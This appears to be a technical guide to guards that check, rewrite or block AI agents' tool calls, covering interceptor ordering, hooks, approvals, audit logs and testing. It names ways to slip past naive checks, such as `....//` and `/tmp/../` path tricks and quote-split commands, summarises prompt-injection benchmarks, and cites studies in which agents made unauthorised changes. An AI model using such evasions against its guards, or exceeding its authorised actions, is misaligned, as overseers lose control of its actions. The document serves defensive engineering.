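| Check, then delete | `exports/....//payroll.csv` | The tool reads `exports/../payroll.csv` |
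| Delete, then check | `exports/../payroll.csv` | The guard blocks the call |

In the first row, the check finds a part named `....` but none named `..`, so the path passes. The deletion then turns `....//` into `../`, much as removing `DROP` turned `DRDROPOP` into `DROP`, so the agent reads the payroll file in the folder above.

Converting a value to its standard form after the check has the same effect. For example, `..` can appear in a web address as `%2e%2e`, and a guard that checks for `..` before decoding the address will miss it. A similar mistake is possible with the sample check in GitHub's *Pre-tool use hook* for the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building on GitHub's coding agent. The sample allows a file operation if the path starts with `/home/user/projects` or `/tmp`. The path `/tmp/../home/user/.ssh/id_rsa` starts with `/tmp` but leads to a private key, so the sample is safe only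 if other software has already resolved the path.

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code expands relative paths before running a developer's own check on a file tool. On Windows, the expanded path contains backslashes, so a check that looks for `/src/` never matches it and the call goes ahead.

Checking the original call as well can be worthwhile, because rewriting can remove evidence. If a redactor strips a card number from an email to a stranger, the final call looks harmless, even though the agent tried to leak the number. A check on the original call can flag the attempt, but the final call still needs its own check.

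### ClawGuard: redact, then apply the rules

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, built a guard with this order for OpenClaw, an agent framework. Before any tool runs, a language model drafts rules from the user's request, and the user confirms them. The guard then handles each call as follows:

1. It replaces passwords, access keys and similar secrets in the arguments with labels.
2. It compares the redacted call with rules about tools, commands, file paths and network addresses.
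3. It blocks the call if the rules forbid any part of it, and asks the user if they neither allow nor forbid some part.
4. It runs the redacted call and redacts the result before the model reads it.

The user therefore approves the same arguments that the tool receives. For shell commands, the guard removes the quotation marks from a copy of the command and checks that copy against the rules. This helps it find disguised commands, such as `r''m` for `rm`. But without quotation marks, one file named `old notes` looks the same as two files named `old` and `notes`, so the copy is less reliable for deciding that a command is allowed.

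Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six sets of attacks. The first row of the table gives the range across the models, and the other rows give averages.

| Attacks | Prevented without ClawGuard | Prevented with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ChatInject (instructions in web pages and files) | 92.8–100% | 99.1–100% |
| SkillInject (instructions in add-on skill files) | 56.7% | 86.7% |
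| MCPTox (instructions in tool descriptions) | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCP Security Bench (instructions in tool descriptions and replies) | 75.9% | 94.2% |

The tests in the first row leave little room for improvement, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 prevented every attack without a guard. The paper's introduction claims a perfect score on these tests with ClawGuard, but its results imply that five InjecAgent attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 and one against Qwen3.5. The gains in the other rows are much larger.

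We can't tell how much the redaction contributed, because Zhao and colleagues didn't run ClawGuard without it. They didn't compare different orders either. In their worked example, an injected command sends a private key to an attacker. The command contains the name of the key's file but not the key, so the redactor finds nothing to remove, and the rules block the call. The redactor's default patterns look mainly for credentials, so we can learn little from the results about rewriting customer numbers or recipients.

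Checking the final call doesn't help if the rules don't cover what is wrong with it. One attack that still succeeded was an instruction to delete paragraphs containing words such as "climate" from a document. The tool and the file were both legitimate, but the payload was harmful.

### Interceptors for the Model Context Protocol

Companies that put guards in front of tools have mostly built their own, and one company's guard rarely works with another's software. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, from April 2026, sets up a working group to standardise these guards, which it calls interceptors. It describes two types, validators, which inspect a message and pass or fail it, and mutators, which change the message.

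The order depends on the direction in which a message crosses a trust boundary, the point where data moves between environments that don't fully trust each other. Degiorgio and Chan (2026), in *Interceptors for MCP*, a talk by two Bloomberg employees, one of whom helps lead the working group, set out the order for senders and receivers. For a tool call and its result, it works like this:

| Step | Order |
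|---|---|
| The agent's side sends the call | Mutate, validate, send |
| The tool's side receives the call | Validate, mutate, run |
| The tool's side sends the result | Mutate, validate, send |
| The agent's side receives the result | Validate, mutate, read |

A sender thus checks exactly what it sends. A receiver checks a message before its own mutators handle it. This order protects the mutators from malformed or hostile input, but it also lets them change the call after its last check. Suppose a validator on the shop's server confirms that a deletion includes a `customer_id`, but the value is an empty string. A mutator then removes empty arguments. The tool receives no customer ID, and if it uses Prisma as the note-deletion tool did, it deletes every customer's notes.

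A Go implementation has the same gap. pkg.go.dev's *chain* (2026) documents a version from April that validates incoming requests and then changes them, without validating them again in that chain. Later versions of the software no longer contain this package, so developers should check the order in the current version. *mcpd Plugins* describes a similar order in mcpd, a gateway between agents and tools, which checks a request's structure before the only step that can change its content. With either design, the tool's own code should validate the arguments again.

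Validators run in parallel because they don't change anything. Mutators run one after another, and each receives the previous one's output. The Go version sorts them by priority number, then alphabetically by name. Suppose the shop has two mutators with the same priority, `email-redactor` and `vault-restorer`. The redactor runs first and masks any email address in the model's text, and then the restorer replaces `[EMAIL_1]` with Dana's address. If someone renames the restorer `address-restorer`, it runs first, and the redactor masks the address that the tool needs. Mutators whose order matters should have different priorities.

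The proposal also includes an audit mode, described in MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record from an outside project. In this mode, a validator logs its decisions but never blocks, and a mutator logs the change it would make but passes on the original message. This lets a team see what a new redactor would do to a week of real calls. But any validator that runs afterwards checks the original calls, so its results don't show whether the redacted calls would have passed.

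If an interceptor crashes or takes too long, the chain can either stop or "fail open", passing the message on without that step. When a redactor fails open, the tool receives the personal data, and when a validator fails open, the call goes unchecked. Failing open is reasonable for a mutator that only tidies the format of a note, but the chain should stop if the failed step protects a selector, a destination or private data. In agentgateway, another gateway for tool traffic, developers choose between stopping and failing open separately for each guard.

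Interceptors aren't yet part of the standard. The charter lists the proposal as a draft, and MCP Hangar reports that a revised version replaced the original text in late April and was still open for discussion on 1 May. Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules, a draft must go through review before the project can accept it. A proposal becomes final only when the specification text, a reference implementation and a conformance test are complete.

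### Hooks that edit a call

Claude Code and the Copilot SDK let developers edit tool calls through hooks, which are pieces of code that run at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. A hook that runs at that point receives the tool's name and arguments and can return a decision together with new arguments.

In Claude Code, the arguments a hook returns replace the entire original set. If a hook for `update_customer` returns a cleaned `changes` object but leaves out `customer_id`, the call no longer specifies which customer to update. GitHub's sample avoids this by copying all the original arguments before changing one, and GitHub warns developers to check that the result still fits the tool's schema.

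Claude Code applies its permission rules to the edited arguments, so a rule that forbids the edited call blocks it even if the hook approved it. A separate hook runs when Claude Code is about to ask for permission. This hook can also edit and approve a call, and Claude Code then checks the edited call against the rules that deny calls or require asking for permission. GitHub's page doesn't mention rechecking edited calls, so a developer using the Copilot SDK should put the final check inside the hook, after the code that edits the call.

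In auto mode, Anthropic's server reviews the call that the model wrote, before the hook edits it. If the hook edits the call and returns no decision, Claude Code may deny the edited call and tell the model that a hook changed it after the review. The model can then submit the edited version as its own call, which the server reviews. If the model repeats the edited arguments exactly, the hook can still block the call or send it to a person, but Claude Code discards any further edit, so any call that runs is the one the server reviewed. Some hooks can change shell commands and file edits without causing this denial.

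Two hooks may also disagree. Anthropic ranks their decisions: a denial overrides a request to ask the user, which overrides an approval. Edited arguments are harder to reconcile. Suppose one hook removes a phone number from an email's body and another corrects the `to` address, both starting from the original call. Because each returns a complete set of arguments, the second edit applied overwrites the first, and the email goes out either with the phone number or to the wrong address. It's safer to do all the rewriting for a tool in one hook.

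An older guide from Anthropic says that hooks run in the order the developer lists them. In its sample list, the authorisation check comes before the step that cleans the arguments. A developer who copies that list should move the authorisation check after the cleaning step, then confirm that the check receives the cleaned arguments.

### When the agent doesn't know about the change

The same guide has an example that redirects every file the agent writes into a folder named `/sandbox` and approves the write automatically. The hook gives the model no explanation. Suppose the shop's agent uses it while preparing this week's refunds:

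1. The agent writes the refund list to `/reports/refunds.csv`, and the hook changes the path to `/sandbox/reports/refunds.csv`.
2. The tool reports success. Unless its message includes the new path, the model has only the old one to go by.
3. The agent runs a shell command that uploads `/reports/refunds.csv` to the payment service. The hook covers only the file-writing tool, so this path stays as it is.
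4. Last week's list is still at that path. The command uploads it, and the shop refunds last week's customers a second time.

Neither the redirected write nor the upload command was harmful by itself. The loss occurred because the agent planned the upload as if the write had gone to the original path. A guard that inspected only the upload would find a path that the agent had apparently just created.

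Both toolkits have a field called `additionalContext` that lets a hook explain an edit to the model. In Claude Code, the reason a hook gives for an approval goes only to a debugging log, so the model doesn't see it. The Copilot SDK also has an option that hides a tool's output from the model. If a hook edits a call and hides its output, the agent has no way to notice the edit.

The explanation should state what ran and what remains undone. If the guard narrows the deletion of old customer records to closed accounts, the agent could receive this:

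```text
CHANGED: the guard added status = 'closed' to the filter of delete_records.
Result: 1,140 records deleted.
Not done: old records with any other status are still in the database.
```

Without the last line, the agent might tell the staff member that all the old records are gone. If the guard has removed private data, the message should include the argument's name and the type of data, but not the value. Restoring a placeholder needs no message, because the call still does what it was meant to do.

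In Claude Code, the agent receives this text with the tool's result, too late to object. For a payment or a deletion, the guard should block the call and suggest the change, as MENTOR does, so that the agent can accept or reject it before anything runs.

### Approval by a person

A person who approves a call should see the arguments that will run, so the request for approval has to come after all the rewriting. Claude Code supports this, because a hook can edit a call and return a decision to ask the user, who then sees the edited version. The guard should restore any placeholders first, so that a staff member sees `audit@records.example` and not `[EMAIL_2]`. Passwords and access keys can stay masked, because nobody needs to read them to judge the call.

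Showing what the guard changed also helps. The screen could show the agent's original filter beside the final one, with the added condition marked. A screen that cuts off a long argument, such as the end of a filter, may hide the part that matters.

The approval must then apply to that call and no other. One way to ensure this is to store a hash of the call, which changes if the call does:

1. After the last rewrite, the guard writes the tool's name, its arguments and the account it will use in a fixed format, and computes the hash.
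2. It shows the person those same details and stores the approval with the hash, an expiry time and a mark that the approval is unused.
3. Immediately before running the call, it computes the hash again. It runs the call only if the two hashes match and the approval is unused and in date.
4. It marks the approval as used before it sends the call.

If another hook changes the recipient in the meantime, the hashes differ and the guard requires approval again. The mark in the last step stops a retry from making an approved payment twice.

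A matching hash shows that the call is the same, but the data it acts on may have changed. A filter that matched 3,000 records when the staff member looked might match 3,400 an hour later. For a bulk deletion, the guard can store the IDs of the matching records with the approval and delete only those. Similarly, the agent may be able to edit `cleanup.py` after the staff member approves `python cleanup.py`, so the hash should cover the file's contents as well.

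Asking for approval again after every change would become tiresome if the guard made many small changes. If the guard rewrites a call before asking, most calls need at most one question. In ClawGuard's tests of ordinary work, agents kept 87% of their usual performance when the guard refused every call that needed approval, and 95% when it could allow up to three such calls per task. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how carefully people read the questions.

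### The log entry

If a customer complains that her record has disappeared, the shop has to find out whether the model chose the wrong record or the guard changed a correct call. It can't tell from a log that keeps only one version of the call. ClawGuard, for example, logs the redacted call, the rules' verdict, the final decision and the time, but not the call as the model wrote it.

An entry for the narrowed deletion could look like this:

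```json
{
  "call_id": "del-0192",
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:22Z",
  "proposed": {
    "tool": "delete_records",
    "arguments": { "filter": "last_order < '2019-01-01'" }
  },
  "executed": {
    "tool": "delete_records",
    "arguments": {
      "filter": "(last_order < '2019-01-01') AND status = 'closed'"
    }
  },
  "rules": [
    { "id": "closed-accounts-only", "version": 4, "action": "rewrite" }
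  ],
  "approval": { "by": "staff-12", "call_hash": "9c41e0..." },
  "result": { "status": "success", "records_deleted": 1140 },
  "agent_told": true
}
```

The `proposed` field holds the call as the model wrote it, and `executed` holds the arguments the tool received. For a blocked call, `executed` is empty. The rule needs a version number because someone may have edited it since. The result should come from the database or service, because the agent's account may be wrong. It should include a count or an ID where possible, since "success" alone would not show that a call had deleted 40,000 records. The last field shows whether the agent's later steps took the change into account.

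The guard should write the log entry before it runs the call and add the result afterwards. If the software crashes in between, the entry has no result, so whoever reads the log knows to check the database. NVIDIA's gateway has a separate phase for reporting to an outside audit system after an operation succeeds. A log that relied on such reports alone would miss blocked calls, failures and crashes.

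Recording the proposed call can defeat the purpose of a privacy guard, because the log then stores what the guard removed. The shop can encrypt the sensitive values, restrict who may read them and delete them after a set period. Ordinary hashes would give little protection, since anyone who obtained the log could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, prevents this and still shows whether two entries contain the same value. But investigating a wrong selector or recipient may require the real value, so those arguments are better encrypted than hashed.

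## Testing the executed actions and choosing between rewriting and blocking

A developer can use a log of both the proposed and the executed call to explain a wrong deletion afterwards. To find such errors before customers do, the developer can run both versions of a call on copies of the database and compare what each one changes.

### The paired-state test

The tester needs a copy of the shop's database and stand-ins for the email and payment services that record every request without passing it on. The copy should hold as many records as the real database, because shortened numbers rarely collide in a small one. For each call, the tester does the following:

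1. Make two copies of the database in the same starting state, with the clock set to the same time.
2. Run the call as the model wrote it on one copy.
3. Put the same call through the guard and run whatever comes out on the other copy.
4. List every record that each run inserted, updated or deleted, and every message that it sent.
5. Compare the two lists and label the pair.

*Δτ-Bench* (2026) defines the difference between two database states, Δ(s, s′), as the set of inserted, updated and deleted records. The test compares Δ(s, s₁) with Δ(s, s₂), where s is the starting state and s₁ and s₂ are the states after the original and the guarded call. A tester who checked only Dana's notes would find the same 12 missing from both copies and overlook the other 39,988 that a call without its filter had deleted.

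| What the guard does | Original call | Guarded call | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a phone number from an email's body | Emails Dana | Emails Dana | Same |
| Rejects an update of C-4417 | Changes Dana's address | Changes nothing | Stopped |
| Cuts order number 824,417 to 4417 | Cancels order 824,417 | Cancels order 4,417 | Wrong target |
| Removes `customer_id` from a note deletion | Deletes Dana's 12 notes | Deletes all 40,000 notes | Wider target |
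| Masks the email address in `save_customer` | Updates Dana's record | Creates a new record | Different operation |

"Same" refers only to the operation and its target, so the tester should note any change of content beside the label. Otherwise a payment cut from 1,500 to 150 would pass as unchanged. If the guard narrows a deletion, the label is "same" for the records that both calls delete and "stopped" for the ones the guard excludes. For calls that only read, the tester compares the returned records and the exact text sent to outside services, because a disclosure leaves no trace in the shop's own database.

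Some differences are not caused by the guard. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent each unaltered query to commercial services twice, and one query returned 3,216,043 results the first time and 3,216,042 the second. Running the original call on a third copy shows which fields, such as creation times, vary on their own.

Free text needs a looser comparison. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated customers can talk a shop's agent into breaking its rules. The benchmark first compares hashes of the two databases, and compares individual fields only if the hashes differ. Most fields, such as a refund's destination, must match exactly. For a few free-text fields, such as the reason on a support ticket, GPT-4.1 judges whether both versions state the same facts.

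The original call is a good reference only if it was right. If the model wrote C-4471 instead of Dana's C-4417 and the guard let the call through, the pair would count as "same" although both calls changed the wrong customer's record. For mistaken and harmful calls, the tester needs to know the database's correct final state, which Hashemi Rad and colleagues obtain by running a list of safe actions on a fresh copy.

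### Valid arguments, success codes and transcripts

It would be cheaper to check the arguments, the service's reply or the transcript, but each can look right when the action is wrong.

Valid arguments are weak evidence that a rewritten call is correct, because the wrong ID can be as valid as the right one, as with C-4471 and C-4417. Every call in Li and Xu's live tests had valid arguments after rewriting, but when they executed 20 scenarios, four gave a different result. Schemas also usually contain few rules to check arguments against. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions, and only 15.2% had a constraint that software could enforce, such as a list of allowed values or a numeric range.

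A success code shows that the service replied, which may not mean that it applied every argument. Li, Guo and colleagues sent these four searches to one commercial directory of people:

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

All four returned 200, the web code for success. The directory requires a comma in a range. When it received a hyphen, it ignored the company size, which is why the last two rows have the same count. A guard that normalised ranges to the more familiar hyphen would cause this failure. An agent that then emailed everyone on the resulting list would reach 132,467 extra people.

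*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a check that every returned record meets the filter. After a rewrite, this check should use the filter the model wrote, since records can meet the guard's version and still be the wrong ones. The tester should use the real service's test account where one exists. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that a simulated service follows the documentation, which doesn't mention that the real service will ignore a badly formatted filter.

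Error messages can mislead too, because a service may save a change and then lose the connection before it replies. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault, and software that simply retried the call produced a duplicate effect in 53% of trials. A tester who relied on the error message would label the first call "stopped", although the change had gone through.

A transcript can overstate an attack's success because the model writes a call before a guard blocks it, and the blocked call may remain in the transcript. Lim and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the environment changed. In one set of 105 Slack attacks against Progent, the success rate was 21.0% (about 22 attacks) when judged from transcripts, but 12.4% (about 13) when judged from executed actions. About nine attacks therefore appeared to succeed but did not.

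Other transcripts omit blocked calls. The guard in *PolicyGuard* (2026) deletes a blocked call from the recorded run and keeps it in a separate log. A tester who read only the recorded run would conclude that the agent had never tried anything forbidden. Reporting attempts and executed actions separately is useful because a guard that stops 50 attempts to leave is relied on more heavily than one that stops two.

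An agent that completes the task may also have made other changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. It replayed each run's successful changes on the starting state and compared them with a list of permitted changes. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent had also done something unauthorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. Many of these requests were so ambiguous that the agent should have asked before acting, and without the ambiguous requests the share was 4.1%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also compares the whole final state, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

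### Harmless calls, harmful calls and whole tasks

A test made up only of attacks favours guards that block almost everything. *Influence Is Not Authority* tested AttriGuard on 24 matched cases, each pairing an authorised action with an unauthorised one that used the same function. The guard blocked 36.3% of the unauthorised actions and 47.1% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

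In the shop example, a tester could pair a harmful call that emails Dana's record to a stranger with a harmless one that emails her invoice to her accountant. A good guard stops the harmful call and leaves the harmless one unchanged. If the guard rewrites the harmful call, the tester has to check what the new call does, because it may still do harm.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine the two kinds of test in one score, in which credit for refusing a harmful request is proportional to the agent's success on matched harmless tasks. In one experiment, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 a guard that reads both the conversation and the tool call. Failures under attack fell from 51.3% to 46.1%, but success on the harmless tasks fell from 88.6% to 74.1%, and the combined score fell from 43.1% to 35.1%.

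Some of the apparent gain in safety came from conversations that ended early. With the guard on, the agent handed 19 conversations to a person before the attack began, compared with one when the guard was off. Hashemi Rad and colleagues exclude these conversations from the attack figures and report how many there were. Excluding them without saying so would make the guard look better than it was.

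Testing single calls also misses errors that appear later, such as when a redirected file led the shop to refund last week's customers twice. The tester should run whole tasks from the same starting state, with and without the guard, and compare the final states, which also reveals half-finished transfers.

Sah and colleagues use paired runs to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover from a fault. Their agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. The equivalent figure for a guard is

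tasks completed both with and without the guard / tasks completed without the guard

This figure excludes tasks that the agent can't do without the guard either. But a model may write different calls from one run to the next, even with the same settings. Repeating the runs without the guard shows how often the outcome changes by itself, and only losses beyond that rate count as the guard's effect.

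### What a small test can show

Suppose x of n trials succeed, and p = x/n. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is the Wilson interval:

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

For 16 successes in 20, p is 0.8 and the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the guard might spoil anywhere from one call in 12 to two in five.

A test with no errors leaves room for doubt too. If the true error rate is u, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% limit:

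u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a guard produces no wrong action in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%. A guard with that error rate that rewrote 1,000 calls a day would cause about ten wrong actions daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no wrong action.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues checked another guard, which uses fixed rules, by replaying 116 safe tool calls. Only 27 of these reached any of its rules, and it blocked none of them. If the 27 were a random sample of safe calls that reach a rule, the guard could still wrongly block just over 10% of such calls.

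These formulas assume independent trials. Thirty calls repeated ten times with different customer names give 300 results, but if each group of ten succeeds or fails together, the test has only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of about 9.5%. *Task Success Is Not Enough* built its 201 tasks from 47 templates, so it calculates intervals with the template as the unit. Sah and colleagues ran each recovery method 960 times, but on only 12 workflows. One method sent an identifier with each request so that services could ignore repeats. Its recovery rate was 10.7 percentage points higher than that of simple retries, but with the workflow as the unit, the interval ran from 0 to 24 points.

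A tester gets more information from new tools, formats and kinds of request than from further copies of the same call.

### The cost of blocking and the cost of rewriting

In the earlier screening example, the screen flagged 288 of 10,000 calls, of which 198 were harmless and 90 harmful. Suppose the guard either blocks all of them or rewrites all of them. The costs depend on five quantities:

- b is the cost of stopping a harmless call.
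- q is the chance that the rewrite changes a harmless action.
- w is the cost of that change.
- r is the chance that harm survives the rewrite.
- h is the cost of that harm.

Blocking costs 198b, and rewriting costs

198qw + 90rh

Dividing by 198 shows that rewriting is cheaper when

qw + 0.45rh < b

The paired-state test estimates q and r. The other three values come from the business: how long a member of staff takes to do a blocked task by hand, how much it costs to restore deleted records, and how much a leak costs in compensation.

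The following two cases use invented figures. In the first, the flagged calls are weather requests, and the guard shortens each address to its city. In the second, the flagged calls are deletions, and the guard edits the filter that selects what to delete. For the second case, we assume the outcome most favorable to rewriting, which is that it removes all the harm from the harmful calls.

| | Weather location | Deletion filter |
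|---|---|---|
| b, stopping a harmless call | £1 | £5 |
| q, chance of changing a harmless action | 5% | 5% |
| w, cost of that change | £2 | £2,000 |
| r, chance that harm survives | 10% | 0% |
| h, cost of that harm | £10 | £2,000 |
| **Cost of blocking** | **£198** | **£990** |
| **Cost of rewriting** | **£109.80** | **£19,800** |

Rewriting is cheaper for the weather requests, and blocking is cheaper for the deletions. The cost of changing a harmless action, w, determines both results. Swapping its two values would reverse them, because rewriting would then cost £19,890 for the weather requests and £19.80 for the deletions.

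The result for the weather requests also depends on r. If 20% of the rewrites failed to remove the harm, instead of 10%, rewriting would cost £199.80, slightly more than blocking. Rewrites could fail this often if the guard shortened the location but left the hospital's name in another argument.

For the deletions, rewriting would become cheaper than blocking if q fell below b/w, which is 0.25%. Showing that q is below 0.25% with 95% confidence would take about 1,200 independent trials without a wrong action. After only 300 such trials, q could still be about 1%, and rewriting could cost about £3,960, four times as much as blocking.

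The choice also depends on the share of calls that are harmful. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, the same screen would flag about 200 harmless calls and nine harmful ones. The loss from harm that remains would fall to a tenth, while the loss from spoiling harmless calls would hardly change. When attacks are rare, the choice depends mostly on whether qw is less than b.

The comparison assumes that blocking a harmful call prevents all harm, although the agent may find another way to do the same damage. It also uses averages, but a shop that could not survive losing its customer database shouldn't accept a small chance of that loss just because the average loss is low.

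Blocking takes up less time if the agent can correct its own call. Sankar and colleagues found permitted corrections for some denied calls by searching after the runs had ended. Tasks succeeded in 16 of the 22 cases where the agent had later written the same correction itself, and in 7 of the other 66. This doesn't prove that suggesting corrections would help, because the agents that found them may have had easier tasks or been more capable. A developer can test this by running the same tasks with and without a suggestion in the refusal message. If suggestions help, b drops from several minutes of someone's time to one more model call.

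### A default for each argument

How much harm a wrong change does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool by whether it only calculates or reads, makes changes that a later call can correct, or makes changes that nobody can undo. Adding these labels takes little work, but a label may become wrong over time. The paper lists a new delivery address as correctable, which for the shop is true only until the parcel leaves.

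Privacy needs a separate judgement because a tool call can disclose information without changing any database. For example, a weather request that includes the name of a hospital sends that name to the weather company, and the disclosure can't be undone.

| Argument and role | Can someone undo the effect? | Default | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather location (selector in a read-only call) | A wrong forecast, yes; a disclosure, no | Rewrite to the city | The city usually gives the same forecast | Keep the region if several cities share the name; ask if the user needs a forecast for an exact spot |
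| Email body (payload) | No, once sent | Rewrite by removing unneeded data | The right person still receives the message | Block if the removed text is the point of the message, such as a booking code |
| Recipient (destination) | No, once sent | Block if the guard can't approve it | A changed address may belong to somebody else | Restore a placeholder that the guard issued, then check the real address |
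| Record ID (selector) | An update, if someone notices and the old values exist; a deletion, only from a backup | Block and point to the lookup result | A changed ID may name another real record | Convert the format if tests show that the service treats both forms as the same ID |
| Deletion filter (selector for many records) | Only from a backup | Block and suggest a narrower filter | A small edit can delete thousands of other records | Add a condition if it can only exclude records, the deletion is reversible, and the agent learns of the change |

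One call may contain several of these arguments. If an email has a private phone number in its body and an unknown address in `to`, the guard should block the call, because removing the number would still let the email go to the unknown address. The rule for recipients also covers a new `shipping_address`, because it acts as a destination.
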